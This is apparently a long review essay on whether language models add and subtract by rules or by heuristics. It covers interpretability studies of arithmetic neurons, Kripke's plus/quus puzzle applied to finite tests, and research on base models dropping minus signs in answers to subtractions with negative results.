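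The researchers used causal interventions to find the relevant parts, copying the activation of one component at a time from a problem such as 21 + 17 into another such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, a few components copied the operands and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where the later layers produced the answer. They then repeated the interventions on individual neurons in those layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on each operation. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it.

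Each neuron responds more strongly to some problems than to others, and many raise the scores of particular answers when they respond. The team plotted the responses over all pairs of operands and found patterns that a person can recognize. They call a neuron a heuristic neuron if at least 60% of the problems it responds to most strongly match such a pattern. 91% of the important neurons met this standard. The table gives the main types, with examples from Llama 3 8B.

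| Type | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|
| Range | sums between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | a number minus itself, for which the neuron raises the score of 0 |

A group of neurons can identify the answer even if no single neuron does. For 226 − 68 = 158, one real neuron responds to differences between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Suppose others respond to differences with a 5 in the tens place, to even differences, and to differences that leave a remainder of 3 after division by 5. Each neuron raises the score of every answer that fits its pattern. 153 and 168 each fit three of the four patterns, but 158 gets the highest score because it is the only number that fits all four.

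To confirm that the model uses these neurons, the researchers switched them off. Switching off the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that matched the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons chosen to match each individual problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of other neurons. In Pythia, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training, which suggests that the heuristics did not replace an earlier method.

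Nikankin and colleagues studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with operands from 0 to 300. Because each answer had to fit into one token, they left out every subtraction with a negative answer and, for the Llama models, every product above 1,000. The study therefore doesn't show how a model produces a minus sign or a product longer than one token. The researchers also caution that models may work differently if they read each digit as a separate token.

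These heuristics work across different ways of writing a problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models each have a common core of neurons for problems written as equations, stories and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The result shows that the neurons play the same role in different formats, so the patterns they match are in the numbers rather than the surrounding words. It doesn't show what had gone wrong in the failed runs, because the copied activations came from the same problem and probably already contained its answer.

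Those who think models learn rules can reasonably reply that the neurons may be parts of something more orderly. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, sorted the neurons of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 by the column of digits they respond to. When they copied the activations of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, copying produced exactly the intended change in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The method also worked for subtraction.

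This looks like column arithmetic, but the main experiments used only problems without carries, and carrying is what joins the columns into a procedure. Yao Yan, in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and could read both the column sums and the carries from its middle layers. This shows that those layers contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models compare measurements, notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

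### When heuristics amount to a rule

Enough heuristics together can determine a number exactly. An answer between 150 and 159 that ends in 8 must be 158. A hundred ranges of ten numbers each, plus ten last digits, would therefore identify every answer from 0 to 999. A model whose neurons detected all of these without error would never make a mistake in that range, and no test of its answers there could distinguish it from a model that used a rule. Zhou and colleagues describe something close to this in GPT-2-XL, where some parts estimate size and others handle remainders. Nikankin and colleagues regard such wave-based accounts as only part of the mechanism, but both groups may be describing the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

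The column procedure still works on problems that the heuristics don't cover. It can produce an answer near 150,000, but a neuron that detects answers between 150 and 180 is no help with one that large unless the model works through the number in chunks. The model then also needs a way to carry between chunks.

Heuristics can also fail within their usual range, in predictable places. When adding two random numbers, a model that looks only one column ahead cannot determine the carry one time in ten, when that column totals 9. With four numbers, the carry into that column can be anything from 0 to 3, so the model cannot determine the carry out of it when the column total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens three times in ten. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel and colleagues, found that models got worse as the number of operands grew, and that this shortcut accounted for the decline.

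Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics have not yet led to predictions as specific. When they compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong, they expected the failures to involve fewer heuristic neurons. The failures involved more on average, and the only shortfall was that these neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. This explains how the model goes wrong, but no one could have used it to choose in advance which problems to try.

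*The Shape of Addition* attributes addition errors to noise in a continuous internal carry signal, which sometimes pushes the signal over the threshold for a carry. If so, a model should be more likely to get the first digit wrong in 148 + 251, where the last two columns add up to 99, than in 141 + 251, where they add up to 92. A model that uses only the next column has to guess the carry in both sums, because that column is 4 + 5 = 9 in each, so its errors should not differ in this way. Comparing error rates on such sums can therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

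## The view that no finite test can identify a rule

The first two views disagree about what goes on inside a network, and people on both sides cite test scores. According to a third view, no set of scores can settle the disagreement, because any finite list of correct sums also fits some rule other than addition. The American philosopher Saul Kripke originally made this argument about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

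### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke invented a function, "quus", that agrees with addition on all of them:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus both give 87 for 34 and 53, but for 68 and 57 addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. When the person answers 125, a sceptic imagined by Kripke objects that they had always meant quus by "plus", so the answer consistent with their past usage is 5. Every sum the person had done before is consistent with their having meant either function.

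Kripke agrees that the story is absurd, but asks what fact about the person makes it false. That fact must pick out addition instead of quus and justify the answer 125. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and doesn't doubt the person's memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic even grants the person access to every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour.

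The sceptic's doubt remains even if the person learned a general method for adding, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. By "count" the person might have meant "quount", an operation that matches counting only in the cases tried so far. Explaining one rule by another therefore raises the same doubt about the second rule. A language model's ability to recite the school procedure for addition doesn't remove the doubt either, because the model might apply the recited text in an unexpected way.

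### Kripke's answers to the main replies

The best-known reply appeals to dispositions, or what the person would answer if asked. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if struck. On this view, a person means plus if they would answer 125, whether or not anyone ever asks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out Kripke's three objections. One is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only on those. Imagining the person with a bigger brain and a longer life doesn't help, because nobody knows what such a person would answer.

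Kripke also pointed out that people can be disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is someone who always answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6. If dispositions determine meaning, this person is not adding wrongly but correctly following some other rule. Kripke's last objection, which he thought the most important, was that a disposition describes only what someone will answer, so it can't explain how meaning determines what they should answer.

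With a language model, dispositions are much easier to study, because anyone can run the model and see what it answers. They are still finite, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so some numbers are too long for it too. Kripke also objected to the idea that a calculator embodies addition. A real calculator has room for only so many digits and sometimes breaks down, and deciding which outputs are breakdowns requires knowing what its designer intended. Breakdowns are even harder to identify in a language model, which nobody designed specifically to add.

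Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which has an arbitrary exception. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. Researchers who study a network are in a better position, because the network certainly computes something and simplicity is a reasonable guide to what it computes. But simplicity doesn't always favour addition, because looking one column ahead for a carry is simpler than following a carry through every column. Baeumel and colleagues found that this shortcut accounted for models' falling accuracy on sums of several numbers.

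Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for such a fact. On this view, we may say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours in enough cases, and an answer is wrong if the community would reject it. Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are finite too, so a whole community could be using a version of quus that differs from addition only on numbers too long for any member to add. Wright (1984) also held that a community is no better off than a single speaker on this point.

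These arguments apply equally to people and machines. Even if a child gets full marks on every arithmetic test, the answers also fit some version of quus. The puzzle therefore can't show that language models in particular lack a rule for addition. Anyone who accepts a varied exam as evidence about the child needs a further reason to reject it for a model. There may be such reasons outside Kripke's argument, for instance that the model has read far more sums than any child.

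Testers also face an easier problem than Kripke's. On the usual reading, Kripke asks what could make it true that someone means plus, even given all the possible evidence. A tester takes the meaning of "+" for granted and wants to know which function the network computes on untested problems. This uncertainty comes from limited evidence, so more evidence, including from inside the network, can reduce it.

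### Models that add only up to a certain length

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the puzzle to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. They trained six open models further on 50,000 additions each, with numbers up to a fixed length, and then tested them on slightly longer numbers. Two of the six scored below 40% even on the lengths they had trained on. The other four had these exact-match scores:

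| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Adding extra number representations during training raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to 73% on numbers one or two digits too long and 10% on those three or four digits too long. Labelling each digit with its column gave 73% and 34% on the same two groups. After the extra training, a linear probe could read the last digit of the sum from Llama 3.2 1B's activations with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%, but the model still got only 0.1% of the longest sums right.

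Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of longer sums would not establish that a model has the rule, which does follow from Kripke's puzzle. They also conclude that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite examples, and they present the collapse as what the puzzle would lead us to expect. Neither claim follows, because the puzzle concerns what success can prove and has no bearing on whether the next answer will be right. The person in Kripke's story gets 68 + 57 right, and the sceptic is still not satisfied. The collapse is still evidence against a general rule, because a model with such a rule should have got most of those sums right.

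The collapse also doesn't show that these models have no rule. There are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 30 digits, so Lucie-7B can't have got 98.6% of its test sums right by memorising 50,000 sums. It may have a general procedure that works up to about 30 digits, or a set of heuristics that amounts to one. Either way, its behaviour is much like quus, except that the change comes at 30 digits instead of at the number 57.

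### Giving a model the rule

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put a rule for addition in the prompt, so that the models only had to apply it. The rule keeps track of what is left of each number, the carry and the answer so far. Each step adds the last two digits and the carry, writes the new digit at the front of the answer and removes the digits it has used. For 95 + 17, the record runs as follows:

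| Left of first number | Left of second number | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 17 | 0 | (empty) |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The remaining carry goes in front, giving 112. Models had to write out every line of this record and then the sum. Each length had 100 problems, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82% to 0%.

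Much of Qwen3-32B's decline could be due to the length of the numbers. Numbers with 35 digits have seven times as many columns as five-digit numbers, so a model that made mistakes at a constant rate per column would fall from 90% to 0.9⁷, or 48%. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not clearly worse than that, given only 100 problems per length. The same calculation gives Llama 25%, so its drop to zero needs another explanation. The rule also helped Qwen3-32B on the 35-digit sums. Without it, the model got 26% right when it gave only the answer and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way.

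The written records reveal more than the scores. Qwen3-32B ran the rule correctly in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right. (This conflicts with an appendix to the paper, which reports no correct runs even under more lenient scoring.) For 55900 + 40560, the model removed the right digits at each step but always wrote 0 as the new digit of the answer. The last line of its record would have given 100000, but it answered 96460, which is correct. Across all lengths, it got the new digit right in 14% of steps and the new carry right in 49%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

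The model was evidently getting its sums some other way. The experiment shows that it can't reliably follow this procedure in this format, but gives little evidence about whether the model has a procedure of its own. The experiment also shows that a correct answer need not come from the rule the tester had in mind. Barman and colleagues found the same in geometry, where they gave models a criterion and 500 yes-or-no questions to apply it to. OLMo 2 32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, but gave both a correct answer and a sound derivation for only 17.6%.

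### What a finite test can prove

Mohsenvand's *Sketchpad* compares models on long sums and products, and also proves two computer-checked theorems about finite tests. One, a mathematical counterpart to Kripke's puzzle, concerns models in which each step can read the earlier steps, as in written working. For any finite set of tests, Mohsenvand constructs a decoder (a network that writes one token at a time) that passes all of them and then makes a mistake on a longer run.

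The task in the proof is very easy. There are two possible states, u and v, and at every step the decoder should write u. One part of it looks up the correct state and gives it a score of R. Another part, which collects information from all the earlier text, adds this amount to the score of v:

4Rk / (S + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after the first, k is the number of those that mark a step, and S is a constant. If S is large, the amount starts small and grows as the text gets longer. Once it exceeds R, the decoder writes v from then on.

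If the longest test has 100 tokens, Mohsenvand's recipe sets S to 305. A 100-token test reaches step 46, where the score of v is only 0.48R. The decoder first goes wrong at step 152. A 1,000-token test would reveal the error, but setting S to 3,005 produces another decoder that passes that test too. Mohsenvand traces the idea to Edward Moore's 1956 result that no finite experiment can identify a machine if there is no limit on how many internal states it might have.

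The theorem shows only that such decoders exist. Mohsenvand built them by hand, choosing S to suit the test, and the proof gives no reason to think that training tends to produce anything like them. A long enough run exposes each of these decoders, so none could pass every test. The theorem rules out certainty, but how confident a tester should be after many correct answers depends on the kinds of network that training is likely to produce.

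The other theorem shows how to get certainty by limiting the input to each step. In Mohsenvand's system, an ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and gives the model three cells at a time, which for addition are a carry and two digits. The model, a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B with some extra trained weights, returns the result of that step. The program writes it on the grid and moves to the next column, and the model keeps no memory of earlier steps. The carry cell is either blank or 1, and each digit cell is blank or holds one of ten digits, so addition has only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible inputs. Multiplication has 1,553, and the tables for subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446.

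If the model is right on every view, it is right on numbers of any length, because each correct step leaves the grid correct for the next. The model was right on all 2,446 views, which took three and a half minutes to check on a laptop. The correct output always scored at least 3.02 points above the next-best one on the model's internal scale, so differences between machines can't change an answer unless they shift a score by 1.51 points or more. A test of long sums would have been less thorough, since nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits used only 202 of the 242 addition views.

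The finite check is enough only because Mohsenvand already knew, from the system's design rather than from any test, that nothing passes from one step to the next except through the grid. The guarantee also assumes that the surrounding program works correctly, which Mohsenvand tested but did not formally prove. The model supplies single steps, and the program does much of the ordering. Before the extra training, the model passed 12 of the 2,446 views, so its later success is not evidence about what models learn from ordinary text.

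Mohsenvand proves that a finite check could also be enough for a model that reads its earlier steps, if the earlier text never shifts any score by as much as half the correct answer's lead. Establishing that condition would require a proof about the network itself, which the paper doesn't give for any ordinary language model.

### Why failure is ambiguous too

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who forgets to carry a 1 still means addition by "plus". Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, or what a person knows, from performance, which also depends on memory, attention and the form of the task. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020, and the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf extended it to language models in 2024. On this view, a model might have a rule for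 addition and still fail a test because something prevents it from using the rule.

One of Barman and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can write the correct formula for a problem and still get the calculation wrong. Models read a word problem about a woman who sells some of her eggs, wrote the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then used it on a matching problem with different numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote correct formulas for 191 of 214 such problems. It then got 181 of those 191 right with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number had 13 digits. It did about as badly on the large numbers when it received the same labelled quantities and solved the problems without the formula.

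One objection to this distinction is that it can excuse any failure. If every wrong answer might be due to some obstacle, no result would count against the claim that a model has the rule. The same problem arises with the person who always answers 10 to 6 + 5, because the answers alone don't show whether they are adding incorrectly or correctly following another rule.

The best way to answer the objection is to identify the obstacle, remove it and test again. Singh and Strouse did this by putting commas into long numbers, after which GPT-3.5 got nearly all of its sums right. The network was the same in both tests, so it already had the ability, and the way the numbers were split into tokens had interfered with it. Improvement after retraining is weaker evidence that a model already had the ability. Column labels raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the longest sums from zero to 34%, but the model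 had trained with those labels, and the training may have created the ability.

Where the failures begin also matters. As Barman and colleagues say, limits of memory or precision should cause a gradual decline. The models in their first experiment failed abruptly, always just beyond the longest numbers in their training, whether those had 6 digits or 30. A general shortage of memory wouldn't produce that pattern, but an obstacle created by training might, because a model that has never had to use a 31st column may have no way of locating one. The researchers acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate difficulty in representing longer numbers from difficulty in adding them.

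### Ruling out particular rivals

A test can't distinguish addition from any function that gives the same answers on the problems tried. It can rule out a particular rival if someone thinks of that rival and chooses a problem where its answer differs from the sum. A model that answers 125 to 68 + 57 isn't computing Kripke's original quus. Tests on shorter numbers can't rule out a version of quus that departs from addition at 1,000 digits, but there is little reason to take that version seriously unless the model's training stopped at about that length.

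A result is stronger evidence for one rule over another when the two rules differ more in how likely they make it. For example, a model might add by the full column rule, or by a shortcut that looks only one column ahead for a carry. On random three-digit sums, the shortcut gets the first digit right about 95% of the time, so its probability of getting a hundred in a row right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170. If the tens column always totals 9, the shortcut has to guess each time, and its probability of getting ten in a row right is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers on these sums are therefore stronger evidence against the shortcut than a hundred on random sums. They are no evidence against a model that looks two columns ahead, which can only be tested with sums in which two neighbouring columns each total 9.

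These figures assume that a model with the full rule never makes mistakes. If it sometimes does, a single wrong answer no longer shows that the model lacks the rule, and testers have to compare how many errors they would expect under each candidate rule, and on which problems. Occasional mistakes hardly matter when a rival rule differs greatly from the full one. For example, a handful of problems with negative answers is enough to identify a model that always subtracts the smaller number from the larger.

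## Whether skill at addition carries over to subtraction and negative numbers

Several recent base models behave much as if they always subtracted the smaller number from the larger. Jobanputra and colleagues gave addition and subtraction problems to eight base models, two from each of the Gemma-2, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama 3 families. Most added almost perfectly and subtracted well when the first number was larger, but nearly all failed when the first number was smaller.

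### Eight base models

The researchers used numbers that each model reads as a single token. For Llama 3 and OLMo-2, these were 0 to 999, and the researchers drew 2,000 problems at random. Gemma-2 and Qwen3 read one digit at a time, so the main test of those four models used only 0 to 9, which allows just 45 subtractions with a positive answer and 45 with a negative one. Each problem appeared in five prompt formats, ranging from little more than an equation to a full instruction to give only the answer.

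Half of the subtractions had positive answers and half had negative ones, so a model that got all the positive ones right and all the negative ones wrong would score 50%. OLMo-2-32B scored about 56% on subtraction and over 99% on addition, and Qwen3-8B scored about 57% and almost 100%. Qwen3-8B's subtraction score seems to include ten problems with an answer of zero, such as 4 − 4, which the paper says were left out. The model got an average of only 2 of the 45 negative problems right in each format, so it could have scored at most 52% on an evenly split set. Ten correct zeros would bring it to 57 out of 100. Five of the eight models scored below 5% on problems with negative answers.

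Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether subtraction itself was the difficulty by rewriting each problem a − b as −b + a, so that 3 − 5 became −5 + 3. The models showed the same gap between positive and negative answers. The gap also appeared with longer numbers of up to three tokens each, although the models made more mistakes on positive answers too. The researchers conclude that the models have trouble producing a negative answer, however the problem is written.

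The wording of the prompts may partly explain these errors. As printed in the paper, all five formats have the word "difference" between the two numbers, and only two include a minus sign. In everyday English, the difference between 3 and 5 is 2, so a model that answers 2 may be using the word in its ordinary sense. The −b + a problems would show whether the wording is responsible if their prompts asked for a sum, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

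The older GPT-3 rarely made mistakes on two-digit problems with negative answers, but the questions used the word "minus" and came after 50 solved examples. A base model can therefore write minus signs reliably, at least when given enough examples.

### Dropped signs and wrong magnitudes

Jobanputra and colleagues report that the models often "produce the correct magnitude but omit the negative sign". They tested this by rescoring the problems with negative answers, ignoring the sign. The table also gives the instruction-tuned versions' scores, which required the correct sign.

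| Model | No examples | No examples, ignoring sign | Five examples | Five examples, ignoring sign | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 0% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7% | 33.8% | 0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 87.7% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
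| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 5.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 90.7% | 100% |

When the prompt contained no examples, only the two OLMo-2 models fit the description. About 95% of their errors had the right magnitude and lacked only the sign, compared with fewer than half of the errors for each of the other six models. Gemma-2-9B's 24.9% is barely better than the 20% a model would score by always answering 1, since 9 of the 45 single-digit problems have an answer of magnitude 1. Gemma-2-9B also did poorly at addition, although the Gemma-2 addition problems involved only two single digits. A model of its size should manage that easily, so the prompts probably confused it.

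Five solved examples raised the magnitude scores to between 88% and 99% but helped much less with the sign. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-13B improved, but neither gave the correct sign on even a third of the problems, and most of every model's errors were now missing signs. The claim about dropped signs is therefore true of nearly all the models, but only when they are given examples.

Solved examples made Qwen3-14B leave out the minus sign more often. It got 64% of the problems with negative answers right with no examples, 55% with five and 15% with ten, while its score for magnitude alone rose from 72% to 89%. Solved subtractions shouldn't teach a model to omit minus signs unless most of them have positive answers, and the paper doesn't report how many did.

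The instruction-tuned versions scored between 88% and 100%, though their higher token limit may explain part of the improvement. OLMo-2's instruction data are public, and Jobanputra and colleagues found subtractions with negative answers in them. The tuned models may have learned from these examples how to solve such problems, or only how to write answers they could already work out.

### Reading the sign from a model's activations

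If a base model computes the sign but doesn't output it, the sign should be present in its activations. Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of three models to predict whether the answer to a subtraction was positive or negative. For single-token numbers, the probes were 100% accurate for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and 99.7% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B. For longer numbers, they were at least 99% accurate for all three models.

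The researchers conclude that the models encode the sign but often fail to express it. The probes do recover the sign from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model has computed it, because the probe could be doing the subtraction. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one activation equals the first operand, a, and another equals the second, b. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 then computes a − b and so recovers the sign, even if the model has encoded only the two operands.

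Models seem to represent numbers partly by size, since the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found includes a term that grows with the number. One could check whether this explains the probe's success by training the same kind of probe on additions such as 3 + 5, which a model can solve without working out which number is larger. If the probe could still identify the larger number, its success on 3 − 5 would show only that the model represented both operands. Jobanputra and colleagues don't report such a check.

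Another weakness of the single-digit results is that they cover only 90 problems. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, enough for a linear probe to separate 90 points in almost any way. The high accuracy on longer numbers is better evidence because a probe can't learn so many problems one by one.

Probes can recover more than the sign. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover both the correct answer and the answer the model gave, and that they worked about as well on a mixture of additions and subtractions as on additions alone. A model can thus fail to use information that a probe recovers, so only a causal intervention can show whether the model uses it.

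### Changing the sign from inside

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, carried out such interventions in five instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied sign errors in longer calculations with written working. One task was to find the determinant of a four-by-four grid of numbers, which is calculated by adding and subtracting products in a fixed pattern. The other was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign with each use. In one determinant, Qwen2.5-72B should have calculated 345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83, but it wrote +120 instead of −120, its only error, and got 323.

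The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign in question and applied the model's final readout at every layer to see whether plus or minus scored higher. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the task, the sign the model wrote had its largest lead over the other sign in the last quarter of the layers. Correct signs mostly followed the same pattern.

The models may still have represented the sign before then. The final readout is suited to the last layer and can miss information that earlier layers represent in another form. A probe trained separately on each layer might detect the sign much earlier.

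Agarwal and colleagues also gave every model the same 48 plain subtractions, such as 476 − 675. About half had negative answers. The models wrote the correct sign in 237 of 240 cases, and Gemma-3-27B made all three mistakes. In four of the five models, the lead again always peaked late. These models have no general difficulty with negative answers, but the test made the sign easy to get right. The prompt required them to show their steps and put a plus or minus in front of the answer, so they may already have worked out the sign in their steps before writing it in the final answer.

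To test whether the models use the information they had located, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separates minus from plus. They then subtracted the part of the activations along this direction in a few late layers. At the highest setting, they subtracted three times that part, which reversed it and doubled its size. In four of the models, this changed the sign in 28% to 81% of the cases where the model had wrongly written a minus. Changes of the same size in random directions altered 1 sign in 923.

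The intervention also removed correct minus signs. In Llama 3.3 70B, it changed 131 of 138 correct minuses in determinants and none of 72 correct pluses. The direction therefore represents "minus" in that model, whether the minus is right or wrong. In Mistral-Small-24B, the intervention was less specific and also changed many correct pluses. In Phi-4, the fifth model, it changed only 3% to 4% of wrong minuses. Phi-4's preference for the sign it wrote was much stronger, and about 15 layers contributed to that preference, so changing a few of them had little effect.

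This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the models' output depended on what the researchers changed. But it concerns how a model writes a sign, not how it determines which of two numbers is larger. The models were also instruction-tuned and already good at signs. The obvious next experiment is to make the same kind of change in a base model that gives 2 for 3 − 5 and see whether it then gives −2.

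### A preference for minus

Agarwal and colleagues collected sign errors from longer calculations and found 1,037 wrong minuses and 491 wrong pluses. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models drop minus signs because they are used to writing positive answers. Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the five models with more wrong pluses.

They traced part of this preference in Qwen2.5-72B to one late layer, which pushed towards minus even when the model went on to write a plus. The base version already had this tendency, and instruction tuning strengthened it. The researchers suggest that the tendency comes from how people write mathematics. People write a negative result as −67 but a positive one nearly always as 67 rather than +67, so a sign in front of a number is usually a minus. The researchers haven't checked this explanation against the training text.

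The preference for minus is consistent with the missing signs in base models. In the middle of a determinant, the alternative to a minus sign is a plus sign, but at the start of an answer it is a digit. A model can therefore produce minus more often than plus and still be more likely to begin an answer with a digit than with either sign. The error count also depends on how often each sign was correct, which the researchers didn't control.

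### Problems with negative operands

A model that has learned how negative numbers work should also answer correctly when they appear in the question, giving 9 for 7 − (−2) and 15 for (−3) × (−5). Some of these problems are poor tests, because a model that ignored the signs of the operands would still get (−3) × (−5) right. A problem like (−3) × 5 would reveal the mistake, since that model would answer 15 instead of −15.

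There is little direct evidence on such problems. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues included 25 additions and subtractions of whole numbers from −10 to 10, such as −1 + (−6), in a test of language models. Their paper reports identical scores for negative numbers and decimals for all 13 models, which is almost certainly a mistake. ChatGPT must still have got at least 20 of these 25 right, because it scored 97% on all 150 additions and subtractions and so missed at most five. This is weak evidence about the models of 2026, and there seems to be no dedicated test of recent models on addition and subtraction with negative numbers.

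The −b + a problems are a partial substitute. A model that ignored the first minus sign would answer 8 to −3 + 5. Most of the base models got such problems right when the answer was positive, so they took account of the minus sign in the question. They had trouble only when the answer was negative.

Longer calculations provide some evidence about multiplication. Agarwal and colleagues describe results from their earlier benchmark, LinAlg-Bench, in which ten models attempted 660 problems about grids of numbers. On the three-by-three grids, the models made 33 sign errors in 2,200 answers. About 25 of these involved signed products or double negatives, such as writing (−3) × 5 as 15 or −(−4) as −4. Since each answer can require many signed products, the error rate per product must be very low. Across grids of all sizes, four of the weaker models made 221 of the 270 sign errors, and Gemini 3.1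 Pro made none. The best models seem to handle signed products reliably, at least for small numbers and when they write out their working.

### Training on one operation to help with another

Tests of finished models can't show whether learning to add makes it easier to learn to subtract. To find out, researchers have to control what a model is trained on. Even then, a small model trained only on sums shouldn't be expected to subtract, because it has had no chance to learn what the minus sign means. A fair test measures whether training on addition helps a model learn subtraction better or faster.

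Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and square roots, either one at a time or all together. The joint training used 10,000 examples of each task except multiplication, which had 3,000.

| Operation | Trained alone | Trained on all five | Trained on all five, with solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 84.1% | 88.0% | 96–97% |
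| Subtraction | 80.0% | 72.8% | 80–82% |
| Multiplication | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15–20% |

Subtraction accuracy fell when the model was trained jointly on five tasks, but the format of the test prompts probably caused most of the drop. The training text mixed the tasks at random, so nearly every problem followed another one, and a problem on its own was unlike what the model had been trained on. Accuracy returned to about 80% when solved examples came first, whether they were subtractions or something unrelated, such as sines. The examples evidently helped more by making the prompt resemble the training text than by showing how to subtract.

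Subtraction thus gained nothing from training on the other four tasks, while addition and multiplication improved, and it is unclear why. Multiplication uses addition, so it could benefit from training on addition, but its score remained very low. The jointly trained model also saw more than four times as many examples as a model trained on addition alone, so some of the improvement could come from general practice with digits. Training on only addition and subtraction would have been a cleaner comparison.

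McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained models on an equal mix of addition and subtraction. They gave each digit an extra label for its position in the number, which helps a model line up the columns. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the models could also add and subtract longer ones. So one small network can learn both operations and still extend each to longer numbers. But the researchers didn't compare these models with ones trained on subtraction alone, so the experiment doesn't show that learning addition helped with subtraction. They also don't say whether any of the answers were negative.

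*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports the clearest case of one operation helping another. Its models learned addition with the digits in reverse order. Models trained on addition alone failed on numbers longer than those in their training. Those also trained on longer problems from related tasks, such as subtraction, could add longer numbers, often up to the length they had seen in the related task.

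Here the transfer was to addition. The models could already add shorter numbers, and the ability to handle longer ones carried over. This fits with Quirke and colleagues' finding that subtraction in their small transformers reused most of the parts built for addition, but only after further training had adapted them. A network can share much between the two operations, but not the sign of a negative answer, because adding two positive numbers never requires one.

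### Three explanations for the missing sign

Given five examples in the prompt, every base model got most of the magnitudes right when subtracting a larger number from a smaller one. Five examples are too few to teach a model subtraction, so the models must already have had some way of finding the size of the answer. Having no rule for such problems would explain the wrong magnitudes when the prompt had no examples, but it fits less well with the results with five examples.

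The models could still lack the part of the subtraction rule that makes the order of the numbers matter, and so give 2 for both 5 − 3 and 3 − 5. The word "difference" in the prompts might have encouraged this error.

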